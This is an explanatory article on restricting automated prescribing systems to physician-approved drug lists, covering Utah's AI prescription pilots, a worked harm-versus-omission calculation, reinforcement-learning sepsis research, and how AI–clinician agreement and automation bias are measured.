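# Limiting AI Prescribers to a Physician-Approved List: Safety Case, Evidence and Failures

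## What it means to limit an automated prescriber to an approved list

An automated prescriber is software that decides whether a patient should receive a prescription drug, and which one, without waiting for a clinician to decide the individual case. One way to limit such a system is to let it choose only from an approved list of treatments that physicians set in advance, and to have it pass every other case to a human. Hospitals and insurers call such a list a formulary, and developers of medical software have adopted the term.

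A system's action set is everything it can do in a given case. For a list-limited prescriber, the set contains only the treatments on the list and escalation, which means passing the case to a human clinician instead of deciding it. Without the limit, the same software could in principle propose any drug on the market in any amount.

Since October 2025, Utah has been piloting automated renewals, which continue a drug that a clinician already chose. It worked first with the company Doctronic and then, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), with Legion Health under an April 2026 agreement. Since October 5, 2026, the state has also been piloting initial prescriptions, which start a new drug, in an acne service from the company Nolla Health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes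 that service.

### One patient, step by step

Ellen, an invented patient, is 27, lives in Ogden and has mild acne. Her route through the system combines elements of the Utah pilots.

The software first has to establish who the patient is. Doctronic planned to have an outside firm verify identities so that nobody could collect several refills through several accounts, according to its proposal, which is attached to the contract the state posted as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The software then takes a medical history. Nolla's patients enter basic health information, including family history, and upload photos of their faces in different lighting, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL.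 Nolla's software analyzes the photos and maps the skin.

The eligibility check comes next. It determines whether Ellen belongs to the group for whom physicians approved the list, and it can end the automated route before any drug is considered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists conditions that block or escalate an acne patient, including an age under 18, pregnancy or breastfeeding, organ impairment, a known contraindication (a reason why the drug is unsafe for that person) and severe acne. Acne counts as severe if it scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which dermatologists usually grade from 0 for clear skin to 4 for the worst cases.

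These rules are precise, but the facts they depend on are less certain. An identity document can confirm Ellen's age, but her pregnancy status is self-reported, and if the severity score comes from her photographs, it is only as accurate as the software's reading of them. If the score is wrong, code that applies the 3.5 cut-off correctly can still admit the wrong patient.

Ellen passes, and the system picks a treatment. The Utah office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin, as examples of what Nolla's AI may order. The AI may not order oral drugs that act on the whole body, oral hormonal therapies or isotretinoin (Accutane). The reasoning is easy to see with isotretinoin, which US pharmacies dispense under iPLEDGE, a program to prevent birth defects and reduce mental health harms, according to *Stay up to date on isotretinoin REMS program* (2026), a notice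 from the pharmacists' association NCPA. A wrong choice of tretinoin cream mostly means some irritated skin and a few lost weeks. The Utah office's general rule is that it is less willing to test where a wrong answer would be worse and harder to undo.

Suppose the system chooses tretinoin. The prescription must also specify the strength of the cream, how often Ellen applies it, how much the pharmacy dispenses and how many refills she gets. A list-limited system can take these details from the approved entry, or at least keep them within limits that physicians set. Doctronic's renewals, for instance, cover 30, 60 or 90 days, and a patient gets only a limited number before seeing a clinician.

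The last check is interaction screening, which compares the new drug with everything else Ellen takes, including supplements. If it finds an interaction, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the prescription goes to her pharmacy, though early in both the Doctronic and Nolla pilots, a physician has to approve it first. That approval is the first stage of staged review, in which oversight loosens in steps. A case can also go to a clinician weeks later. Nolla checks in with its patients every week, and its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that those who are not getting the results they want move up to one of the company's clinicians.

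In a second version of this case, the only change is that Ellen's acne flares along her jaw each month with her menstrual cycle. Doctronic's *Can an AI Doctor Prescribe Acne Medication?* describes this pattern as typical of hormonal acne and recommends a tablet, spironolactone, as potentially very effective for the right patient. Nolla's AI cannot order it. If a good dermatologist would have chosen spironolactone, Ellen is an out-of-list case, a patient whose best treatment is not on the approved list, whether or not the system notices. She still meets every eligibility rule above. If she goes home with a cream that does little for her, the extra months of acne are an omission cost, which is harm done because the best treatment was not available to the system.

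### What the list contains

The approved lists in Utah's renewal pilots range from roughly 20 drugs to roughly 200. Doctronic's list covers conditions from asthma to hypertension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's as containing only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. People can change a list even when the software cannot, and Utah has already had two drugs removed from Doctronic's.

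What physicians specify for each drug matters more than the length of the list. A list may give only drug names, pair each drug with the conditions it is approved to treat, or also set a dose range, a maximum duration and the patients to exclude.

Whether an approved list specifies conditions as well as drugs can determine which renewal requests go to a clinician. Doctronic's original list had 192 lines, most of them pairing a drug with one or two conditions. It listed spironolactone for heart failure and hypertension, but not for acne. Suppose Ellen already takes spironolactone for acne, on a dermatologist's prescription, and asks a renewal system for another 90 days. Her request would pass if the list contained only drug names, but under a strict reading of a list of pairs it would go to a clinician.

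A man of 70 who takes spironolactone for heart failure would qualify under both the list of bare names and the list of pairs. But spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, as does lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the same list. In someone with failing kidneys, the two together can raise potassium enough to disturb the heartbeat. A full entry could screen for this risk in the list itself, for example by excluding patients with advanced kidney disease or requiring a recent potassium test.

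Doctronic's list has no such fields. The company relies on an eight-part medical history, which covers the reason for the drug, side effects, interactions, recent illness and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. That may well catch the man with failing kidneys. But his protection then depends on how well an AI conducts the interview, and a good safety record for closed lists would not be evidence of how well it does so.

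The agreement leaves Ellen's case open too. It forbids Doctronic to use its AI to renew unlisted medications, but the ban does not cover a listed drug taken for an unlisted condition. She would plausibly still reach a physician, because the history includes a check on why she takes the drug, and cases outside established guidelines go to a human. Some of the drug-condition pairs are so broad that they exclude very little. For example, the conditions listed for prednisone, a steroid with dozens of uses, are "Inflammation" and "Allergy".

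Fuller entries take physicians more work to write and keep current, and every extra condition sends some patients to a clinician they did not need to see. Those referrals lower the completion rate, which is the share of all requests that the system settles without escalation.

### Limits in code and limits in instructions

An approved list limits an AI prescriber only if it is built into the system. Developers can instruct the AI model to choose only from the listed treatments and hand over all other cases. Or they can enforce the limit in ordinary code outside the model, so that the model's output is only a proposal. That code could offer the model a numbered menu and accept only a number, or it could let the model write freely and check the drug against the list before anything goes to a pharmacy.

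An instruction to stay on the list changes how likely the model is to do so, because a language model generates its output from learned patterns and the instruction is one more piece of text that influences that output. A good model may comply nearly always, but its compliance rate can only be estimated by testing. If 1,000 test cases produce no off-list drug, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (With no failures in *n* independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/*n*.) That figure also assumes that real patients resemble the test cases, so it does not apply to a person trying to trick the system.

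If every prescription has to pass through code outside the model that compares it with the list, and that code works, an off-list drug cannot reach the pharmacy, however badly the model errs or however cleverly a user manipulates it. Engineers can verify this guarantee by reading and testing a fairly short program. But it covers only the fields on the list, so the model can still pick the wrong item from the list, accept a false history or fail to notice that the list doesn't cover a patient's case.

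The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants limits on initial prescriptions to be written in code. Future proposals must show "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", meaning checks that always give the same answer to the same input. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's statement that its system cannot improvise treatments and can select only from preapproved pathways. This is the company's own account, but an outside auditor could test it.

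*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update on the renewal pilot, shows the limits of such guarantees. The office reported hard stops against unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances, the drugs that US law restricts because of their potential for abuse. It also reported that outside testers hired to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Both can be true, because a hard stop on opioids would not prevent a user from lying to obtain a drug on the list. The office was probably right to claim less than a guarantee when it judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

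Doctronic also proposed to have a language model review every patient interaction. This monitor can be separate from the prescribing model, but it has its own error rate. The contracts add a legal limit. Doctronic's contract bans off-list drugs, and the state refrains from enforcing its licensing rules only while the company keeps to the terms. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), confines the company to the activities in its approved proposal, and any change needs the signatures of all parties. These terms give a company strong reasons to build the limit properly, but they do not block an off-list prescription from reaching the pharmacy.

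Instructions to the model are still useful when code enforces the list. It is hard to write a rule that detects an inconsistent medical history, but developers can tell a model to escalate when it finds one.

### Renewals and initial prescriptions ask different things

In a renewal, the patient requests a specific drug, and the approved list filters these requests. Doctronic's patients photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software then checks Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician. A licensed clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug, so the remaining questions are whether the drug still works, whether it causes problems and whether anything else has changed.

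For an initial prescription, the system has to work out from the patient's complaint what condition they have, judge how severe it is and choose a treatment from the approved list. The Utah office accepts that starting a treatment carries higher clinical responsibility, and says it supervises these pilots more closely for that reason.

Cases that fall outside the list are harder to detect in initial prescriptions than in renewals. When a patient asks to renew an unlisted drug, the software can detect this by comparing names. With an initial prescription, nobody has named the missing drug. Ellen, with her monthly flares, looks like any other patient with mild acne unless the software's questions cover timing and her answer makes it stop.

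Renewals have their own weakness because the system inherits the earlier diagnosis and any mistake in it. How much the system should know about the patient is disputed. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to the health record held by a patient's regular provider. It weighed the advantages of access against the fact that renewals elsewhere in US health care are often based on little information.

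### Escalation as an action

The model's options should include escalation to a physician as well as drugs. If designers leave escalation out of a numbered menu, the model has to pick a treatment for every patient who reaches that menu. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article first published in JAMA Health Forum, lists automatic escalation among the Doctronic pilot's meaningful safeguards. Patients in that pilot can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one.

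Companies in the Utah program must treat escalation to a physician as the tool working correctly, and the state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Removing that incentive entirely will be hard because physicians' time costs more than software.

Some patients the software cannot help are not referred to a clinician. Under Doctronic's proposal, if the software cannot confirm who the patient is or read the details on the label, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support. This amounts to a refusal for someone whose blood pressure tablets run out on Friday.

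The value of an approved list depends first on whether it reduces harm overall, counting both the dangerous prescriptions it prevents and the harm to patients who need a drug it leaves out. Regulators rely on concordance, the share of cases in which the system's decision matches a clinician's or is acceptable to one. This measure may miss the harm from omitted drugs, because a physician who reviews a choice from a short list may never think of a drug that is not on it. The list's value also depends on whether anyone notices out-of-list cases like Ellen's, and whether those patients reach a person who can prescribe what they need.

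## The theory of why fewer options can mean less harm

An approved list can reduce harm only if the software makes mistakes. If the software always picked the best treatment, removing options could never help and would sometimes rule out the best one.

### Harm removed and harm added

Let *A* be the set of all treatments and *S* the approved list, a small subset of *A*. For a patient *x* and a treatment *a*, let *h*(*x*, *a*) be the expected harm of giving *a* to *x* rather than the best treatment in *A* for that patient. The best treatment scores zero, and a useless but harmless cream scores above zero because the patient stays ill longer than necessary. An open system chooses from all of *A*, while a closed system chooses from *S* or escalates to a clinician. Escalation has its own score, which covers the delay, the clinician's time and the chance that the clinician makes a mistake.

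Adding up the harm over all patients gives a total *H* for each system, and the difference between the totals has two parts:

*H*(open) − *H*(closed) = gain − omission cost

The gain is the harm from the open system's wrong choices, minus the harm from the closed system's wrong choices for patients whose best treatment is on the list. The omission harm is all the harm that patients whose best treatment isn't on it suffer under the closed system. The system escalates some of these patients, which does them a little harm, and treats others with a listed drug that isn't right for them. The list is worth having if the gain is larger than the omission harm.

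A short list does not guarantee less harm. If an open system mostly errs by confusing two common drugs, and both are on the list, the closed system will make the same mistakes. Removing options can also create new mistakes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes an AI agent that was trained on intensive care records and could decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and blood pressure drugs to its options. In a list-limited prescriber, escalation should prevent this problem.

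A list does more for the worst case than for the average. Suppose physicians approve it for a group of patients *E*, having satisfied themselves that no listed drug does more than an amount *b* of harm to anyone in that group. Then:

*h*(*x*, *a*) ≤ *b* for every patient *x* in *E* and every treatment *a* in *S*

This bound holds however badly the software chooses, but only for patients in *E*. Lisinopril, for example, is safe for most adults with hypertension but can kill a fetus. If the eligibility check wrongly admits a pregnant woman, the physicians' approval does not protect her. Escalation needs a similar bound, which depends on how quickly a clinician responds.

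An imperfect check can raise the limit on harm to an individual much more than the limit on average harm. Suppose harm to a correctly admitted patient is at most *b* = 2, but 1 in 100 admitted patients is admitted wrongly and could suffer harm of up to 50. The limit on average harm then rises from 2 to about 2.5, while the limit for any one admitted patient rises to 50 because nobody knows which patients were wrongly admitted.

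### When the list breaks even

In a hypothetical service with 1,000 patients, 100 need a treatment that is not on the approved list. An AI system that is not limited to the list errs in 40 cases. Ten of those errors are serious and cause 50 units of harm each, and 30 are minor and cause 2 units each, for a total of 560 units.

The approved list makes the ten serious errors impossible. The closed system still makes minor errors in 3% of the 900 patients whom the list covers, and these 27 errors add up to 54 units of harm. Each escalation adds 1 unit. Each time the system fails to notice that the list doesn't cover a patient, and treats the patient from the list, it adds 12.

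| System | Errors | Escalations | Missed out-of-list cases | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 560 | 0 | 0 | 560 |
| Closed, misses none | 54 | 100 | 0 | 154 |
| Closed, misses 37 | 54 | 63 | 444 | 561 |
| Closed, misses 50 | 54 | 50 | 600 | 704 |
| Closed, misses all 100 | 54 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,254 |

The gain is 506 for every version of the closed system (560 minus 54), while the harm from omissions ranges from 100 to 1,200. Each missed patient adds 11 to that harm, which is 12 for the miss minus 1 for the escalation that didn't happen, so the two systems break even at about 37 missed patients. With these numbers, the closed system has to catch nearly two-thirds of its out-of-list cases before the list does any good overall.

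The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the open system is. If it made five serious errors instead of ten, its total would be 310, and the closed system could miss at most 14 patients. If it made only one, its total would be 110, lower than that of a closed system that missed no patients. The case for a list therefore weakens as AI models improve. But a developer who wants to drop the list has to show that serious errors are that rare. Showing with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 representative test cases with no serious errors.

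Escalating more readily helps only up to a point. If the closed system also escalated 200 patients whom it could have treated, its total would rise by 188, and it could miss at most 19 out-of-list cases. If it escalated all 1,000, its total would be 1,000, much worse than the open system's.

The same figures show when to escalate an individual patient. If a patient has a probability *p* of being an out-of-list case, treating that patient from the list causes an average harm of 12*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*), where 0.06 is the average harm from minor errors (54 divided by 900). Escalation causes a harm of 1, so it is better when *p* is above about 8%. Since 10% of all patients are out-of-list cases, a closed system that cannot identify them should escalate everyone, and the service would be better off with the open system. Much of a list's value therefore depends on how well the system detects patients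 the list doesn't fit.

### What reviewers can check in a finite list

Physicians can review 20 drugs one at a time and list who should not take each one, but they cannot do this for every drug on the market at every dose. A short list also concentrates testing. If developers spread 1,000 test cases evenly over 20 drugs, each drug gets 50, and 50 cases without a failure put the upper limit on that drug's failure rate at about 6%. If they spread the same cases over 192 drugs, each drug gets about five, which is too few to reveal much.

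A good reason to keep lists short is that the number of drug combinations to check grows much faster than the list. A list of *n* drugs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so halving a list removes about three-quarters of its pairs. Doctronic's original list had 192 lines. If each were a separate drug, there would be 18,336 pairs and more than 1.1 million groups of three. A list of 20 drugs has only 190 pairs.

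Pairs matter because drugs that are safe alone may not be safe together, as with spironolactone and lisinopril. Some dangerous combinations involve three drugs, such as lisinopril, ibuprofen and a diuretic, which physicians call the "triple whammy" because together they can injure the kidneys. Patients can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so even a reviewer who checked all 18,336 pairs on the list would miss this combination if ibuprofen wasn't listed. Interaction databases cover many of the known pairs, so reviewers don't have to start from nothing. But protection against interactions then depends on the database and an accurate record of what the patient takes, and has little to do with the length of the list.

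### Four ways the argument fails

**The right drug may be missing from the list**, as it is for Ellen when her acne is hormonal. Checking each listed drug won't reveal the problem, because nothing is wrong with any of them. Physicians can make this less likely by adding drugs, but each addition creates new drug pairs and more chances to choose badly.

**The software misclassifies the case.** Rosacea can look like acne in a photograph, and tretinoin can irritate skin with rosacea. A system that mistakes rosacea for acne may apply every rule on its acne list correctly, but the physicians' bound on harm does not cover that patient because they approved the list for acne.

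An approved drug can be unsafe for a particular patient even when the diagnosis is right and the eligibility check works as designed. Physicians approve drugs for groups, and even a carefully defined group will include some people who differ from the rest in ways that affect whether the drug is safe for them. Clindamycin gel, for example, is unsuitable for people who have had colitis after taking antibiotics. If the designers left out a question about that history, the software could prescribe the gel to someone who has it.

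**The list is out of date.** Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An automated prescriber whose 2003 list included the drug would have kept prescribing it until someone removed it, as Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. A list can also become outdated when a better drug comes along. Leaving that drug off the list then does more harm, even though nothing visibly goes wrong.

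Physicians prescribe differently, so others may not repeat one physician's mistake. A mistake in the list affects every patient who matches the entry, but one edit corrects it for all of them.

### Learning a treatment policy from old records

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long studied a related problem. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose a series of actions by rewarding good outcomes. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each state a patient might be in. In medicine, researchers usually train policies on old hospital records, because they cannot ethically let untested software experiment on patients. The records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, so the software has to estimate how the alternatives would have turned out. These estimates can be far too high where there is little data, and a policy that always picks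 the treatment with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones.

Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The policies their software learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Most of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The software therefore rated minimal treatment as potentially better, even though hardly any of them had received it.

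The best-known sepsis policy is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions to a US teaching hospital. Every four hours, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, including zero, which made 25 combinations. The system gained 100 points if the patient survived to 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. On records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, the researchers estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions. The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received.

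Those 25 combinations offer less protection than a short approved list. The highest fluid level covered anything above 530 milliliters in four hours, so limiting the options did not cap the dose. The system also had no way to decline to advise and hand a difficult patient to a clinician, although it could recommend giving nothing.

The researchers also limited the system to treatments that clinicians had given relatively often, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. This technique, called action masking, removes forbidden treatments before the software compares the rest, so an overly optimistic estimate for a forbidden treatment cannot affect the choice. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) used an explicit cut-off in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In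 each state, their software could consider only treatments that appeared at least five times in the training records, or the most common one if none appeared that often.

An approved list is also a mask, but physicians write it. A mask based on past records allows bad habits and removes treatments that are rarely used but right for a few patients. The AI Clinician's mask was also fairly loose. Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the AI's recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237, nearly a third, where 5% or fewer had.

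Jeter and colleagues also objected that giving no drugs seemed to score better than the clinicians' real decisions. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method for estimating a policy's value ignores patients whose treatment differed from the policy. For a no-drug policy, this leaves only patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest. This is a fair defense of the AI Clinician against this comparison, but it also shows how fragile the method is. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that evaluating a policy from records is very difficult, and said their system was nowhere near ready for use with patients.

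For each decision in a patient's stay, the method divides the probability that the new policy would make it by the probability that clinicians would, then multiplies these ratios together. If the policy recommends only one treatment in each state, a patient gets zero weight whenever clinicians chose a different treatment even once. A typical stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues had about 13 decisions. If clinicians agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, only 1 patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or two or three of the 19,275 patients in the dataset. Researchers have ways to use more of the data, but Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, judged all the versions they tested unreliable for sepsis.

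They also found that the policies were unstable. When they repeated the training with a different random starting point for sorting patients into 100 states, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Limiting the software to 25 options did little to make its choice among them consistent.

### Near-equivalent options and dead ends

More recent methods make the restriction depend on the data available for each treatment. The sepsis experiments in *medR* (2026) use batch-constrained learning, which considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to choose in a similar state. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of treatments with little supporting data. Both still choose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Staying close to the recorded treatments makes wildly wrong estimates less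 likely, but if clinicians tend to give too much fluid, the policy will too.

Another approach gives the final choice to a clinician. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed policies that return a set of treatments for each state. A doctor can then choose between near-equals using things the software doesn't know, such as which side effects a patient would rather avoid. For this to be safe, every choice from the set has to be acceptable, so they define the value of a set as the value of its worst member. Tang and colleagues turned this into a condition:

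*V*(*s*) ≥ (1 − *ζ*)*V*\*(*s*)

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best possible policy from state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the value if the clinician always makes the worst choice from the sets offered, and *ζ* is the largest fractional loss the designer will accept. With *ζ* at 0.05, a clinician who always chooses worst loses at most 5% of *V*\*(*s*).

The calculation has to assume bad choices at later steps as well. If it allowed a 5% loss at each of ten steps, each time assuming that all later decisions would be perfect, the total loss could reach 40%. Tang and colleagues proved that their method of building sets works when a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis data met neither condition, so the proof does not cover their sepsis result, which depends on experiment.

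In records of 20,940 sepsis patients, half of the states had more than one near-equivalent option at a *ζ* of 0.05. Healthier patients had more options on average. But the software also rated very high doses of both treatments as near-equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that some patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. A physician would hardly consider very high doses and no treatment interchangeable, but the reward counted only survival.

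In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to learn only which treatments to avoid. They argued that finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would turn out, while records may contain enough bad outcomes to show that a particular treatment should be avoided. They define a dead end as a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with probability at least *λ*, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − *λ*. For example, a treatment that leads there 80% of the time may be chosen at most 20% of the time.

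To estimate these probabilities, the software receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. It learns a value for each treatment in each state. With the sign reversed, that value is the patient's risk of death after the treatment if all later care is the best possible. Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on held-out patients from a set of 19,611. Under their stricter threshold, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who were 24 hours from death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

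Those flags do not show that the treatments caused any deaths. Dying patients receive different care because they are dying, and the records may omit things their doctors saw. Fatemi and colleagues had no data from a separate hospital and did not ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments. They warn against using the method on its own to withhold treatment.

In principle, excluding dead ends could protect a patient for whom an approved drug is unsafe, because the exclusions change with the patient's condition. But physicians can read all of a fixed list before anyone uses it, which they cannot do with a neural network's estimates.

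### Sepsis research since 2025

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) narrowed the 25 options to a single decision. They trained a model to decide when to add vasopressin, a second blood pressure drug, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick. Treatment that matched the model's advice was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

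Earlier vasopressin may not explain all of that difference. *ABC'S of AI* reports that randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a smaller and uncertain effect on deaths, with a relative risk of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A model whose main option is to start a drug might also overuse it, like the agent that could only intubate, and the records alone cannot show whether 87% is too many.

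*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomized trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when a patient's dose of other blood pressure drugs reaches either a low or a high fixed threshold. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps, but not whether the model's timing for each patient is any better.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) also apply the 25 combinations to a language model in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Their code restricts the model's output to valid dose levels. They first train the model to imitate clinicians. At each decision, it generates eight proposals, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the highest estimated value. Because every proposal comes from the model trained to imitate clinicians, the final policy can differ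 from that model only to a limited extent.

On 500 held-out patients, this policy scored 0.214 higher than clinicians (interval 0.091 to 0.300) on a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1. Among 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the difference was only 0.058, with an interval that included zero. In this experiment, a closed set of options did little by itself. The same small language model, given the same 25 options but not the clinical training, had lower estimated values than clinicians under both evaluation methods.

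The evaluation problem of 2018 also remains. Using one standard method, Pei and colleagues estimated a value of −0.517 for a policy in the style of the AI Clinician and 0.667 for clinicians. Using another, they estimated 0.646 for the policy and 0.567 for clinicians. They caution that even their favorable estimates rest on few effectively matching patients, and that their system would need testing in practice before any clinical use.

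Averages can also hide cases where a restricted system does badly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that chooses among twelve treatment plans. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than the clinicians' decisions. This advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and in patients whose viable treatments varied widely.

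The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat six complex invented cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments, although *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that sepsis resuscitation arguably has no ground truth. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a treatment that the panel considered optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider, 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. The only statistically clear difference was between a single recommendation and options to avoid.

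When physicians saw several options, they moved toward those options whether the advice was good or poor, which is a problem for the idea that software should offer clinicians a set and let them choose. This would be harmless if every option in the set were guaranteed to be nearly optimal, but estimates from old records are a weak basis for such a guarantee. Physicians given a single recommendation did much better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it on the dose grid, and those choices were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

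## Agreement studies and how agreement with clinicians is measured

The harm that an approved list prevents or causes is hard to observe directly, so developers and regulators usually measure how often the AI agrees with clinicians instead. Very different studies can produce the same percentage, so whether 96% agreement is impressive depends on what the clinician saw before deciding, how similar two decisions had to be to count as agreement, and which cases the researchers excluded.

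### What counts as agreement

In the simplest design, a clinician sees the system's choice and approves or rejects it. Both Utah pilots began this way, so agreement rates from their early stages reflect how often a physician was willing to sign. The design adds little work because the review is already part of the patient's care. But physicians may sign prescriptions they would not have written themselves.

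In a stricter design, a clinician chooses a treatment for the same patient without seeing the system's answer. The clinician's choice is still treated as correct whenever the two differ. To find out which decision was better, researchers can have experts grade both without knowing which came from the software.

Researchers also have to decide how close a match must be. They can require the same drug and dose, or accept any choice from a set of reasonable treatments. Suppose a system prescribes tretinoin cream for Ellen, whose acne flares each month and would respond best to spironolactone:

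| Design | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves or rejects | Tretinoin is a standard acne drug, so the physician signs | Agreement |
| Dermatologist chooses blind | The dermatologist asks about her cycle and prescribes spironolactone | Disagreement |
| Experts grade both, source hidden | The graders find tretinoin acceptable but spironolactone better | The clinician scores higher |
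| Any guideline treatment counts | Tretinoin is in the guideline set | Agreement |

Measured agreement can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic at Cedars-Sinai, where physicians could view recommendations from K Health's AI system. Under its strict rule, a visit was concordant only if the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and the referrals all matched, and 56.8% of visits met that standard.

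Measured agreement is higher when the definition of agreement is looser. In the 102,059 virtual visits covered by *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and any diagnosis on its list 84.2% of the time. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer software, includes a lung cancer tool that matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases, or 76% when partial matches were also counted.

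Low agreement with clinicians does not always mean bad prescribing, because an agreement score depends as much on what the decisions are compared with as on the scoring rule. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that picks from a closed set of options at every step. It compared the agent's drug orders with what emergency patients had actually received, using a score that reaches 100 only when the two lists of drug classes are identical. The agent scored 40.3, or 50.7 if two interchangeable blood thinners counted as one. However, 88.2% of its drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the hospital's documented first-day care.

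### When the clinician sees the answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that measured it in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians were given advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

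Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice included planted errors. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Only half of the second group's cases contained a planted error, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

A physician who adopts a wrong suggestion turns a disagreement into an agreement. Let *q* be the agreement there would be if clinicians decided blind, and *d* the share of would-be disagreements in which they defer to the system:

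observed agreement = *q* + *d*(1 − *q*)

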